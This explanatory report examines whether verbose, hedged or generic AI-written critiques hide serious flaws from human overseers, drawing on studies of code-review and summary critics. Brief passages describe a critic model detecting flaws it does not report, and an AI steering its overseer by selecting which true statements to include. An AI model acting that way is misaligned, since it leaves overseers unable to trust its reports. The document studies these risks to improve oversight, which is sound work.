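# Verbosity and hedging in AI critiques as a threat to oversight

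## What AI critiques are for, and the argument that noise defeats them

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to judge AI work that people cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

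Much of the research concerns training, where a model learns from human judgments. If the judges keep missing some kind of error, the model can learn to produce work that looks good but isn't. The problem also comes up after training, whenever someone has to accept or reject finished work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is then often one person judging one model's answer. Software is the clearest case. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review.

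One proposed remedy is a second AI model that reads the work and writes down what is wrong with it. Such a model is a critic. Its whole text about one piece of work is a critique, and each separate point in the critique is a remark. The overseer is whoever must decide, with the critique in hand, whether the work is acceptable. OpenAI already has a critic review every proposed change to its own code, and by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. (*Comprehension Audits* holds that no frontier lab has a documented scalable oversight protocol in production. Whether that is consistent with OpenAI's practice depends on whether one round of AI comments counts as a protocol.)

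The scheme assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A reviewer looking for a bug in a thousand lines of code has to consider every line, but a reviewer checking a reported bug can start from the line in question. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and concede that it sometimes fails. A plan for solving climate change may raise economic questions that are as hard to settle as the plan itself. Maja Trębacz gave a more everyday example in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer. Several times she thought one of its comments on her old code was wrong, and it took her an hour of digging to find that it was right.

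People may also skip the checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, on examples that an AI assistant got wrong, human raters did worse when they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning than when they had no help.

### The 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used summaries as their test case. Paid contractors, called labelers, wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. The dataset had more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages. Labelers then read summaries written by a model and criticised them, listing problems roughly from most to least important. Their instructions were to raise one problem per remark and to be specific, with "This answer could be better" as the example of what not to write. Each remark also got a severity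 grade of minor, medium, major or critical, each meant to be about twice as bad as the one before.

The team trained language models to imitate these remarks by supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict text that a person wrote. The same model learned both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that any information it had about a summary's mistakes as the writer would also be available to it as the critic. In a later round, labelers marked which of the model's remarks were valid and helpful. The model also learned to predict those marks, and its predictions gave each remark a helpfulness score.

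In the main test, labelers read a summary of a longer passage and had to write down every criticism they could think of. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the critic's criticisms and could adopt any of them with a click. These were sorted by helpfulness score, with duplicates removed. The assisted labelers produced about 50% more criticisms. On model-written summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for labelers working alone.

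The count of flaws could rise simply because people accept whatever critiques they are shown. To test for this, the team had labelers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and record the flaw. Other labelers found this reference flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms of their summaries were valid, and approved 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without. The critic therefore helped labelers find more flaws with little loss of accuracy.

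Nor did the extra reading seem to cost anything. In an earlier trial, the team varied how many of the critic's remarks the labelers saw:

| Remarks shown | Minutes per summary | Remarks the labeler made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 |

This is evidence against the idea that a longer critique gets in the reader's way, but the conditions favored the critic. Labelers had no time limit, and the critic's remarks were already sorted. More importantly, their job was to collect criticisms, so adopting a trivial one was part of doing it properly, whereas an overseer has to accept or reject the work. Minor remarks increased the most in the main test, though major and critical ones increased too, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the criticisms found with assistance were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky". OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help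 humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's announcement of the work, adds that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which leaves little room for assistance to make a difference.

The team was at least as interested in whether a critic reports everything it detects. They compared two ways of picking the better of two summaries. One relied on the model's bare estimate of whether a summary contained flaws. For the other, the model wrote a remark on each summary and a person judged how valid and severe the remark was. If the bare estimate picks better summaries, the model is detecting something that it fails to put into words. The estimate did pick better summaries, by about the same margin for small models as for large ones. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the remarks did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions, so the gap depends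 on the task. Some of the gap may be impossible to close. For example, a model might recognise a certain labeler's writing style and correctly guess that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws, but it couldn't turn that into a useful remark.

Newer models show something similar. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that reason step by step often reach the right answer despite mistakes that researchers have planted in their reasoning, without ever mentioning the mistakes.

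That gap is a worry about critiques that contain too little, whereas the argument from noise is about critiques that contain too much.

### Five remarks on one function

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Only four of the 33 participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure version, against four of the 14 without one. The assistant's code frequently checked whether the path began with "/safedir" and left it at that. A typical attempt might look like this:

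```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    p = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not p.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(p)
```

The check only compares characters, so a file at /safedir_private/keys.txt passes because its path also begins with "/safedir". Jupyter Server, the backend for Jupyter web applications, had the same mistake until version 2.18.0. According to OSV's *GHSA-5789-5fc7-67v3* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a logged-in user with the folder "user1" could access and change the files of "user10" through "user19". The entry lists the severity as high.

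The function is also vulnerable to symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. abspath() does not follow them, so a link inside /safedir can lead anywhere on the machine. A careful programmer would use both realpath(), which resolves links, and commonpath(), which compares paths directory by directory. The Python documentation's *os.path* page describes both functions.

Here are five invented remarks that a critic might make about the function.

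| Kind | Remark |
|---|---|
| Serious flaw | startswith("/safedir") also accepts /safedir_private/keys.txt, which is outside the permitted directory. |
| Nitpick | The variable name p is uninformative; full_path would be clearer. |
| Generic remark | Input validation and error handling could be more robust. |
| False alarm | A caller can escape the directory by passing /safedir/../etc/passwd. |
| Serious flaw, hedged | startswith("/safedir") may possibly, in some cases, also accept a path such as /safedir_private/keys.txt. |

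A serious flaw is a defect that should change the overseer's decision about the work. Nobody should accept this function once they know about /safedir_private, for example. A nitpick is correct and specific but too minor to affect the decision. The variable does have a poor name, but renaming it wouldn't make the function any safer. A generic remark would be true of almost any work of the same kind. The one in the table applies to nearly every function and doesn't tell the overseer where to look.

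A false alarm reports a flaw that does not exist. The escape route in the table fails because abspath() resolves the ".." (which means "go up one level" in a path) before the check, leaving /etc/passwd, which the check rejects. The route still looks plausible, and it would work against a cruder function. To dismiss the remark, the overseer has to know how abspath() behaves or look it up, which takes about as long as confirming the serious flaw.

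The last row makes the same claim as the first but adds hedges, words such as "may" or "possibly" that weaken a claim. The hedges are unwarranted here because anyone can confirm the flaw by creating the directory and calling the function.

Suppose the critique consists of the first four remarks. Precision is the share of a critic's remarks that report real flaws. Two of the four do (the serious flaw and the nitpick), so precision is 2/4. Some studies also require that the flaw matter, which lowers precision to 1/4. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Measuring it requires a complete list of flaws, and no one could list every petty flaw in a function, so it makes sense to count only serious ones here. The function has two serious flaws, and the critique reports one but misses the one involving symbolic links, so recall is 1/2.

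Replacing the plain statement of the serious flaw with the hedged one doesn't change precision or recall, but an overseer in a hurry might well treat the two critiques differently.

### The argument from noise

The worry about AI critiques is that they fail in practice even when the critic has found the flaw. It comes down to four premises:

1. AI critics make many remarks that do not matter.
2. The wording of the remarks does not show which ones do.
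3. Overseers with limited time therefore miss the serious flaw, or discount it.
4. The usual ways of measuring and training critics do not correct this.

If all four are true, a critic can have excellent recall and still do little for oversight. Noise could hide a flaw from the overseer even if the critic has no intent to mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses a related danger, in which an AI system makes only accurate statements but steers the overseer by choosing which ones to include.

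Each premise is an empirical claim, and each could turn out to be false.

The first claim has some support in the samples that Saunders and colleagues published. In one, the critic made five different remarks about a summary of a news article, all about the spelling of "principals". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. Still, the amount of noise depends partly on settings. Trębacz describes telling a model to report only the most serious bugs, which raises its precision and lowers its recall.

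If the second premise is false, the first hardly matters, because an overseer who can tell at a glance which remarks are important can ignore the rest. A critic could grade its remarks by severity, or state a confidence for each, which would help if the confidence matched how often such claims are true. The helpfulness score from 2022 was an early attempt at sorting remarks, but it was not encouraging. In another of the published samples, the top score, 0.892, went to a remark that the last sentence of a summary was irrelevant, while a remark that the summary made a claim that was not in the article scored 0.779. That is a single sample, but Saunders and colleagues also suspected that the score might favour nitpicks over severe flaws.

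The third premise is about people, and the 2022 experiment is least informative here because its labelers had no time limit. Perhaps a competent programmer skips the remark about the variable name in two seconds and loses nothing. Whether the problem lasts depends on the fourth premise. If developers already score and train critics on whether their remarks matter, noise is a temporary defect of early systems. Trębacz and colleagues say they trained OpenAI's code reviewer with this in mind and accepted somewhat lower recall to do so.

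The strongest counterargument is that a missed flaw does far more harm than a wasted minute. If a security hole takes one eight-hour working day to clean up, which is a low estimate, and a worthless remark takes two minutes to dismiss, then a critic can make 240 worthless remarks for every hole it catches and still break even. Trębacz and colleagues accept a version of this argument for automated checks during training, where they put catching mistakes ahead of avoiding false alarms, but they reverse those priorities for human readers.

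The result depends heavily on how long it takes to dismiss a remark. At an hour each, the time Trębacz needed to verify some of hers, the break-even number falls from 240 to eight. The calculation also assumes that the overseer still recognises the useful remark and acts on it after reading all the useless ones, which the third premise contradicts. The critic should nearly always speak up if useless remarks only take up the overseer's time. But if they also make the overseer less likely to act on the useful one, then past some point a longer critique catches fewer flaws, however quick each remark is to read.

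## Longer critiques catch more flaws and raise more false alarms

A critique can be long because it makes many remarks or because each remark is wordy. Volume here means the number of remarks. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had several models review the same proposed changes to open-source software. On one set of changes, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged about 2.7 remarks per review, but Claude's reviews were about 610 words long and GPT's about 340.

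Adding words to a critique mostly makes it take longer to read. Adding another remark also makes the critique more likely to report a serious flaw and more likely to contain an error.

### CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that they had trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Most of the training data came from "tampering", in which a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The team also asked contractors to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts.

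The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented problem?
- How concise was it?
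- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings. It then used the reward model's scores to train the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps so that its outputs score higher. ChatGPT was trained in much the same way. The contractors had instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so training penalized false alarms and nitpicks from the start.

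To compare CriticGPT with people, the team had contractors write critiques too. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors, who didn't know which critiques came from a model, preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. On code with natural errors, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier reviewer had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

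CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the biggest reason is that the contractors made fewer remarks. The next biggest, in order, are that the contractors sometimes didn't know the relevant software library and that some of the bugs were hard.

CriticGPT's critiques also contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than people's did, though less often than ChatGPT's. In some cases a contractor worked in a team with CriticGPT, starting from its draft and editing it as needed. Contractors often deleted remarks and less often added any. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than people's.

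In one published sample, CriticGPT made three remarks on ChatGPT's attempt at the "/safedir" function from the study by Perry and colleagues. The first covered both serious flaws, saying that startswith() is insecure because of symbolic links and similarly named directories. The second objected that the function opens files only for reading and the third that it prints error messages, and both warned of possible security problems. CriticGPT ended by insisting that all these issues be fixed. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the lesser ones. An overseer judging by tone alone would have had little reason to prioritize the first remark.

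The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a replication without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

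These two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% leaves out answers in which the critic found no problems. If the critic had reported problems in only a quarter of the answers, the rate across all answers would also have been 6%. The 24% also means that about three-quarters of the critiques that reported problems in supposedly flawless answers did not change the rating much.

In another experiment, contractors chose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, instead of rating critiques. They had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The team's explanation is that the critic could not spot the bugs, so this result is not evidence that noise in the critiques hid them.

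### Choosing how many remarks to make

Because longer critiques catch more bugs but are also noisier, McAleese and colleagues built a method for controlling the number of remarks after training, called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes each remark as a quotation from the code followed by a comment, and the method exploits this format:

1. The program adds the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick some part of the code and comment on it. The model writes four alternative critiques this way.
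2. The reward model scores the four, and the best two survive.
3. The program removes the signal that ended each surviving critique and adds the opening mark again, which forces another remark. The model writes four continuations of each survivor, making eight new critiques.
4. The best two survive again, and the process repeats until there have been four rounds. This yields 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.
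5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest total of r + λh, where r is the reward score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a length setting that the user chooses.

Suppose one candidate critique makes two remarks and has a reward score of 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.7. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the short critique wins. With λ at 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one wins. The totals are equal when λ is 0.1, because the three additional remarks then add 0.3 points, which offsets the long critique's lower reward score.

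The team tried four length settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five remarks per critique. Critiques with more remarks were more comprehensive but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Raising the length setting therefore trades precision for recall, without retraining the model. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff than the models reached alone at any setting.

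McAleese and colleagues admit they did not know which point on the curve was best. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data at every setting and compare the resulting models, which was too expensive. They used four remarks as the default.

Some of the trade-off would appear even if the extra remarks were as good as the first ones. On their form, the contractors marked whether a critique contained at least one invented problem. If each remark independently has a 10% chance of being invented, a critique with two remarks contains an invention 19% of the time, and a critique with five does so 41% of the time. Precision is 90% in both cases. So a longer critique can be more likely to mislead someone even if each of its remarks is just as trustworthy.

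### A reader with time for three remarks

Whether a long critique hides a flaw depends on how many remarks the overseer can check and the order they come in. Suppose an overseer can check three remarks and recognizes the serious flaw if one of them points it out. Critic A makes two remarks, and half the time one of them points out the serious flaw. The overseer checks both, so the chance of finding the flaw is 0.5.

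Critic B makes ten remarks in random order and includes the flaw 70% of the time. The chance that the flaw is among the first three remarks is 0.7 × 3/10 = 0.21. Critic B detects the flaw more often, but the overseer finds fewer than half as many flaws with its help.

If B puts its most serious remark first, the chance rises to 0.7 and B is clearly better. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect, because B matches A as long as the flaw is among its first three remarks in about 71% of the cases where B reports it. Even in random order, B overtakes A once the overseer has time to check eight remarks.

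Yang and colleagues provide a realistic version of this calculation. They traced known bugs back to the changes that had introduced them, and had AI reviewers examine those changes without knowing that there was a bug. Each reviewer had to rank its remarks by severity. Three other models then judged whether any remark matched the bug. By chance, two of the reviewers closely resemble critics A and B on the 500 bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change:

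| Critic | Remarks per review | Reports the flaw | Flaw is in the first three remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A (invented) | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.66 | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| Critic B, random order (invented) | 10 | 70% | 21% |
| Critic B, most serious first (invented) | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to be comprehensive | 10.83 | 70.2% | 53.2% |

(For the two real reviewers, the third column counts only the first ten remarks.)

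Claude Opus 5 ranked its remarks imperfectly but far better than chance. A reader with time for three remarks would find more bugs with its long reviews than with GPT-5.5's short ones, and so would a reader who looks only at the first remark (37.8% versus 29.0%).

Those are two different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate volume. Yang and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed the instructions, from standard ones that asked only for important findings to ones that asked for comprehensive findings. On the same 500 bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3.57 remarks to 5.39, and the share of bugs caught in its first three remarks rose from 45.6% to 48.8%. Claude Opus 5 went from 6.78 remarks to 10.83, and its share fell from 55.4% to 53.2%. That is a difference of 11 bugs, which could easily be chance, so at worst the four additional remarks pushed a few bugs out of the first three.

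Yang and colleagues found that 89% of the bugs reviewers caught were among their first three remarks, but most of the models made only two or three remarks in total. For the comprehensive Claude Opus 5 reviews, which are a harder test, the figure was 76%. The study didn't measure precision, so it doesn't show how many of the other nine or ten remarks in those reviews were correct. The scoring also assumes that a reader who sees the right remark believes it.

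### Has the trade-off eased?

The tradeoff between catching more flaws and raising more false alarms looked as strong as ever in early 2026. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes that had each introduced a known bug. In one condition, the model reviewed the change once. In the other, it then rechecked its review, with instructions to look for missed bugs. A judge model classed each remark as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion, or noise.

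With the second look, GPT-5.2's recall rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the number of useful remarks for each noisy one fell from 5.11 to 1.95. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, that ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so more than half of its remarks were noise. GPT-5.2 does not seem to have padded its reviews, because its published recall and precision imply that it made fewer remarks with the second look, about 6.4 per change instead of 7.6.

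Eight months later, the same team reported the opposite in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which again compared single-pass reviews with self-revised ones but added two models and used three judges with new instructions. This time, self-revision raised both detection and the share of useful remarks for every model. Both studies included GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and the same 174 changes, so the reversal probably comes from the new scoring or from differences in how the team ran the reviewers. Usefulness is also hard to judge consistently. When three experienced developers labeled 60 of the remarks, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

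*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used programs with hidden tests instead of judgments of usefulness. All the programs passed the tests that the critic could see, but 110 defective programs failed the hidden tests, while 150 correct programs passed them. A false alarm was any objection to a correct program that the critic considered serious enough to block it.

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three different kinds of critic caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0%. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which told the critic to look for what the visible tests don't cover, raised detection by 30.9 percentage points and false alarms by 20.7. (Recall was low partly because the task was unfair. Of the 57 defective programs that none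 of these critics ever flagged, 44 seem to have failed over behavior that the specification left open.)

So in late 2026, asking the same critic to try harder still increases both recall and false alarms. A better critic can improve this tradeoff. When Dong gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra four readings each, Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs and flagged almost the same share of correct ones. Dong describes this comparison as exploratory.

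Filtering also helps. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading objected to it, which lets every false alarm through. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each change ten times, then merge the reviews into one, discarding remarks that seemed wrong. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The published figures imply that precision was poor but stayed at about 17%.

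The software around a model can have an even larger effect than the model's instructions. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and had AI agents look for them by clicking through the pages. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked in a simple loop with its notes and the last three screenshots, it filed 383 reports and found 42.1% of the defects. In Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents, it found 72.6% with fewer reports (237), and precision rose from 11.0% to 31.2%.

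### How much of the volume is noise

The first premise of the argument from noise is that AI critics make many remarks that do not matter. The figures can support almost any conclusion about this premise, depending on which remarks count as mattering. In the first CR-Bench study, GPT-5.2's single-pass reviews had a precision of 3.6% when only hits on the known bug counted, but the judge considered 83.6% of the same remarks useful.

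The lower number understates the critiques' accuracy, because the known bug may not be the only real one. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the Claude Code reports that matched none of their planted defects, and 11 described real defects already in the applications. But the higher number overstates how much the critiques help an overseer, since the "useful" remarks included style suggestions, which would seldom change a decision to accept or reject the work.

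Comparisons between tools are more informative, because the same standard applies to each tool. Zeng and colleagues ran several review tools with the same underlying model, DeepSeek-R1. One tool made 7.95 remarks per change and found 28.4% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Another made 1.66 remarks per change and found 25.5%. The first tool thus made over six more remarks per change, but its recall was only about three percentage points higher. Some of the extra remarks may have been correct points that the human reviewers missed, but most were probably not worth an overseer's time.

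Reviewers in everyday use differ just as widely. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), OpenAI's Codex averages about 0.9 remarks per proposed change, while Amazon Q averages 4.9, or 8.1 when reviewing code it wrote itself. The first premise therefore holds only for some critics, depending largely on how their developers set them up. A critic that averages less than one remark per change can hardly bury a serious flaw among minor ones, but a low-noise critic may fail to report the flaw at all. In CR-Bench-v2, the judges found 78.0% of the remarks by Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs.

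## Remarks that are true but tell the reader nothing

Some remarks are correct but useless. A programmer who hadn't opened the file could have written the remark that the "/safedir" function's input validation and error handling could be more robust.

To test whether a remark is generic, a reader can check whether it would still be true of most other work of the same kind with only the names changed. If 95% of functions could use better error handling, a reader learns almost nothing from being told that this one could. By contrast, the remark that `startswith("/safedir")` also accepts `/safedir_private/keys.txt` would be false of almost any other function.

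Remarks can also be useless for other reasons:

| Kind | Example | True of this function? | True of most others? | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic remark | Error handling could be more robust | Yes | Yes | The reader could have guessed it |
| Nitpick | The variable name p is uninformative | Yes | No | It is too minor to affect the decision |
| False alarm | /safedir/../etc/passwd escapes the directory | No | No | The flaw doesn't exist |
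| Already known | A symbolic link can lead outside the directory | Yes | No | The programmer's own notes mention it |

Whether the remark about symbolic links in the last row is useful depends on the reader. It would be the most valuable remark in the critique for an overseer who hadn't seen the notes.

### Two hard cases

Whether a remark like "There are no tests" is generic depends on the other changes in the project. If nine out of ten changes come with tests, the remark distinguishes this change from most others and may be the best reason to reject it. If the project has no tests at all, the remark is true of every change, so it can't help anyone choose between changes. Such a generic remark can still be important, since it may describe the project's worst problem, but the overseer needs to hear it only once.

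Standard warnings are harder to judge. In one review collected for *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), ChatGPT told developers to "ensure there are appropriate security checks" on who can create apps. That is good advice for any such feature, but if this feature lacked the check, the advice would also point to the most serious flaw in the change.

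Whether a warning is worth reading depends on when the critic gives it. Suppose 2% of changes lack a permission check. If the critic attaches a warning about this to every change, a change with the warning still has only a 2% chance of lacking the check. If the critic gives the same warning whenever the check is missing and on only 1% of other changes, that chance rises to 67% (0.02 out of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01).

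An overseer usually doesn't know how often a critic repeats itself, so the critic should make a claim that could be false, such as "createApp() never checks the operator's role". The overseer can quickly confirm or reject that claim, but can't do the same with good advice that starts with "ensure that", because such advice can never be wrong.

### Generic comments in code review

Crupi and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 179 proposed changes to open-source Java and Python projects. Human reviewers had left 447 comments asking for improvements to these changes. The team gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo the original code and the changes for each file the humans had commented on, and asked it to list any issues or answer "none".

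ChatGPT made 1,290 comments but fully matched only 45 of the 447 human ones. To learn whether its other comments were any good, two of the researchers classified 292 of the 1,189 that matched no human comment. They had planned to sort these into meaningful and not meaningful, but after the first 30 they added new categories, because some comments weren't wrong, just too general to act on. They also set aside 23 comments that they didn't feel qualified to judge, which left 269:

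| Category | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic: asks whether additional changes are needed | 44 | 16% |
| Generic: asks the developer to double-check the change | 34 | 13% |
| Generic: summarizes the change | 8 | 3% |

Generic comments thus made up 32% of the total. The researchers judged them by reading, without trying them on other changes. Their count includes summaries, which are useless because the developer already knows what the change does. The swap test would not count a summary as generic, since it is true only of the change it describes. Without the summaries, the share is 29%.

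However, the table leaves out generic remarks that happened to match a human one. In a review of the Ray project, ChatGPT wrote that the new code lacked detailed comments explaining its rationale. Crupi and colleagues give this as an example of a remark it made in almost any review. A human reviewer had proposed new wording for one particular comment in the code, so the researchers recorded a partial match.

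ChatGPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, so 32% is a poor guide to current critics. The study's more lasting finding is that a remark can be true but useless, and that such remarks can be common enough to need their own category.

### General advice that turns into a false alarm

A critic that applies general advice without checking whether it fits will sometimes say something false. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that Meta has rolled out to more than 5,000 of its engineers, and reports two of the reviewer's failures.

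In one failure, the reviewer saw the C++ keyword "new", warned of a possible memory leak and suggested a smart pointer, which frees memory automatically. The warning was a false alarm because this code used a special form of "new" that builds an object in memory the program already has, though the advice would be sensible for most code that uses "new". In the other failure, the reviewer nitpicked by suggesting that a simple three-line fetch be moved into a shared function. Both remarks depend on particular lines of code, so neither is generic.

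Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied false alarms on a larger scale. They gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked whether the code met the stated requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, the models rejected these shares of the correct solutions:

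| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Jin and Chen call this overcorrection. They classified 4,190 explanations by main reason. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, it invented requirements that nobody had stated. In 13.2%, it claimed errors at boundaries, such as using "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement.

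A vague claim of faulty logic may sound generic, but the programs were correct, so it was a false alarm. (A few explanations complained about speed or style. Some of those complaints may have been true, in which case the model treated a nitpick as grounds for rejection.)

Unlike a remark that is true but empty, a false alarm can be tested. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on a set of tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly. No such test could catch "error handling could be more robust", because the remark is true and offers nothing to run.

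### AI reviews of scientific papers

Peer review is the other area where researchers have studied generic criticism closely. In an early study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues ran something like a swap test, using GPT-4's feedback on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They then used GPT-4 to extract the criticisms from each review and match them with those of human reviewers. On the Nature papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer, slightly more than the 28.58% overlap between two humans.

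GPT-4's feedback could have overlapped with human reviews because it made complaints that fit any paper. To check, the team compared its feedback on each paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field. The overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR, where the other paper came from the same year's conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's feedback was specific to each paper, because far fewer of its comments matched those of human reviewers after the feedback was shuffled among papers. That holds for the comments that matched, but the test can detect only the kinds of generic remark that humans also make. Suppose GPT-4 tells every author to discuss the wider implications of their work, and human reviewers seldom do. The remark would rarely match a human comment before or after the shuffle, so the test would probably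 miss it. This is plausible because GPT-4 commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as humans did. About 42% of its comments on the Nature papers matched no reviewer's, and the test can't show how many of those were generic.

Of 308 researchers who tried the system on their own papers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful, but only 31% rated it at least as specific as that of peer reviewers. One wrote that the reasons it gave for rejection were "too vague and not domain specific". *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a later system of several cooperating models that reduced the rate of generic comments from 60% with GPT-4 to 29%. The 60% rate is hard to reconcile with the 0.43% overlap unless the shuffle misses most generic comments.

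The swap test also works on whole reviews. According to *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), the concerns in a useful review should change with the quality of the paper. One AI reviewer in that study had moderate overall accuracy but rejected nearly every paper the conference accepted, so an editor could learn little from its rejections about whether a paper was good.

Human reviewers make generic remarks too. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues had an AI system read human reviews and privately suggest improvements to the reviewers. It looked for vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional language, and most of its suggestions concerned vagueness. It judged that only 2,692 (12%) of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback needed no improvement. Either human reviewers are very often vague, or this is another case of a model finding fault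 because it was asked to.

Among reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This probably overstates the benefit, because the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, and the revised reviews were on average 80 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues themselves cite evidence that length biases people who evaluate reviews.

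Some revisions also changed the wording more than the substance. One reviewer had complained that a paper didn't look beyond image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection, and the reviewer pasted the question in. The question was easier to answer than the complaint, but the reviewer hadn't found a new flaw.

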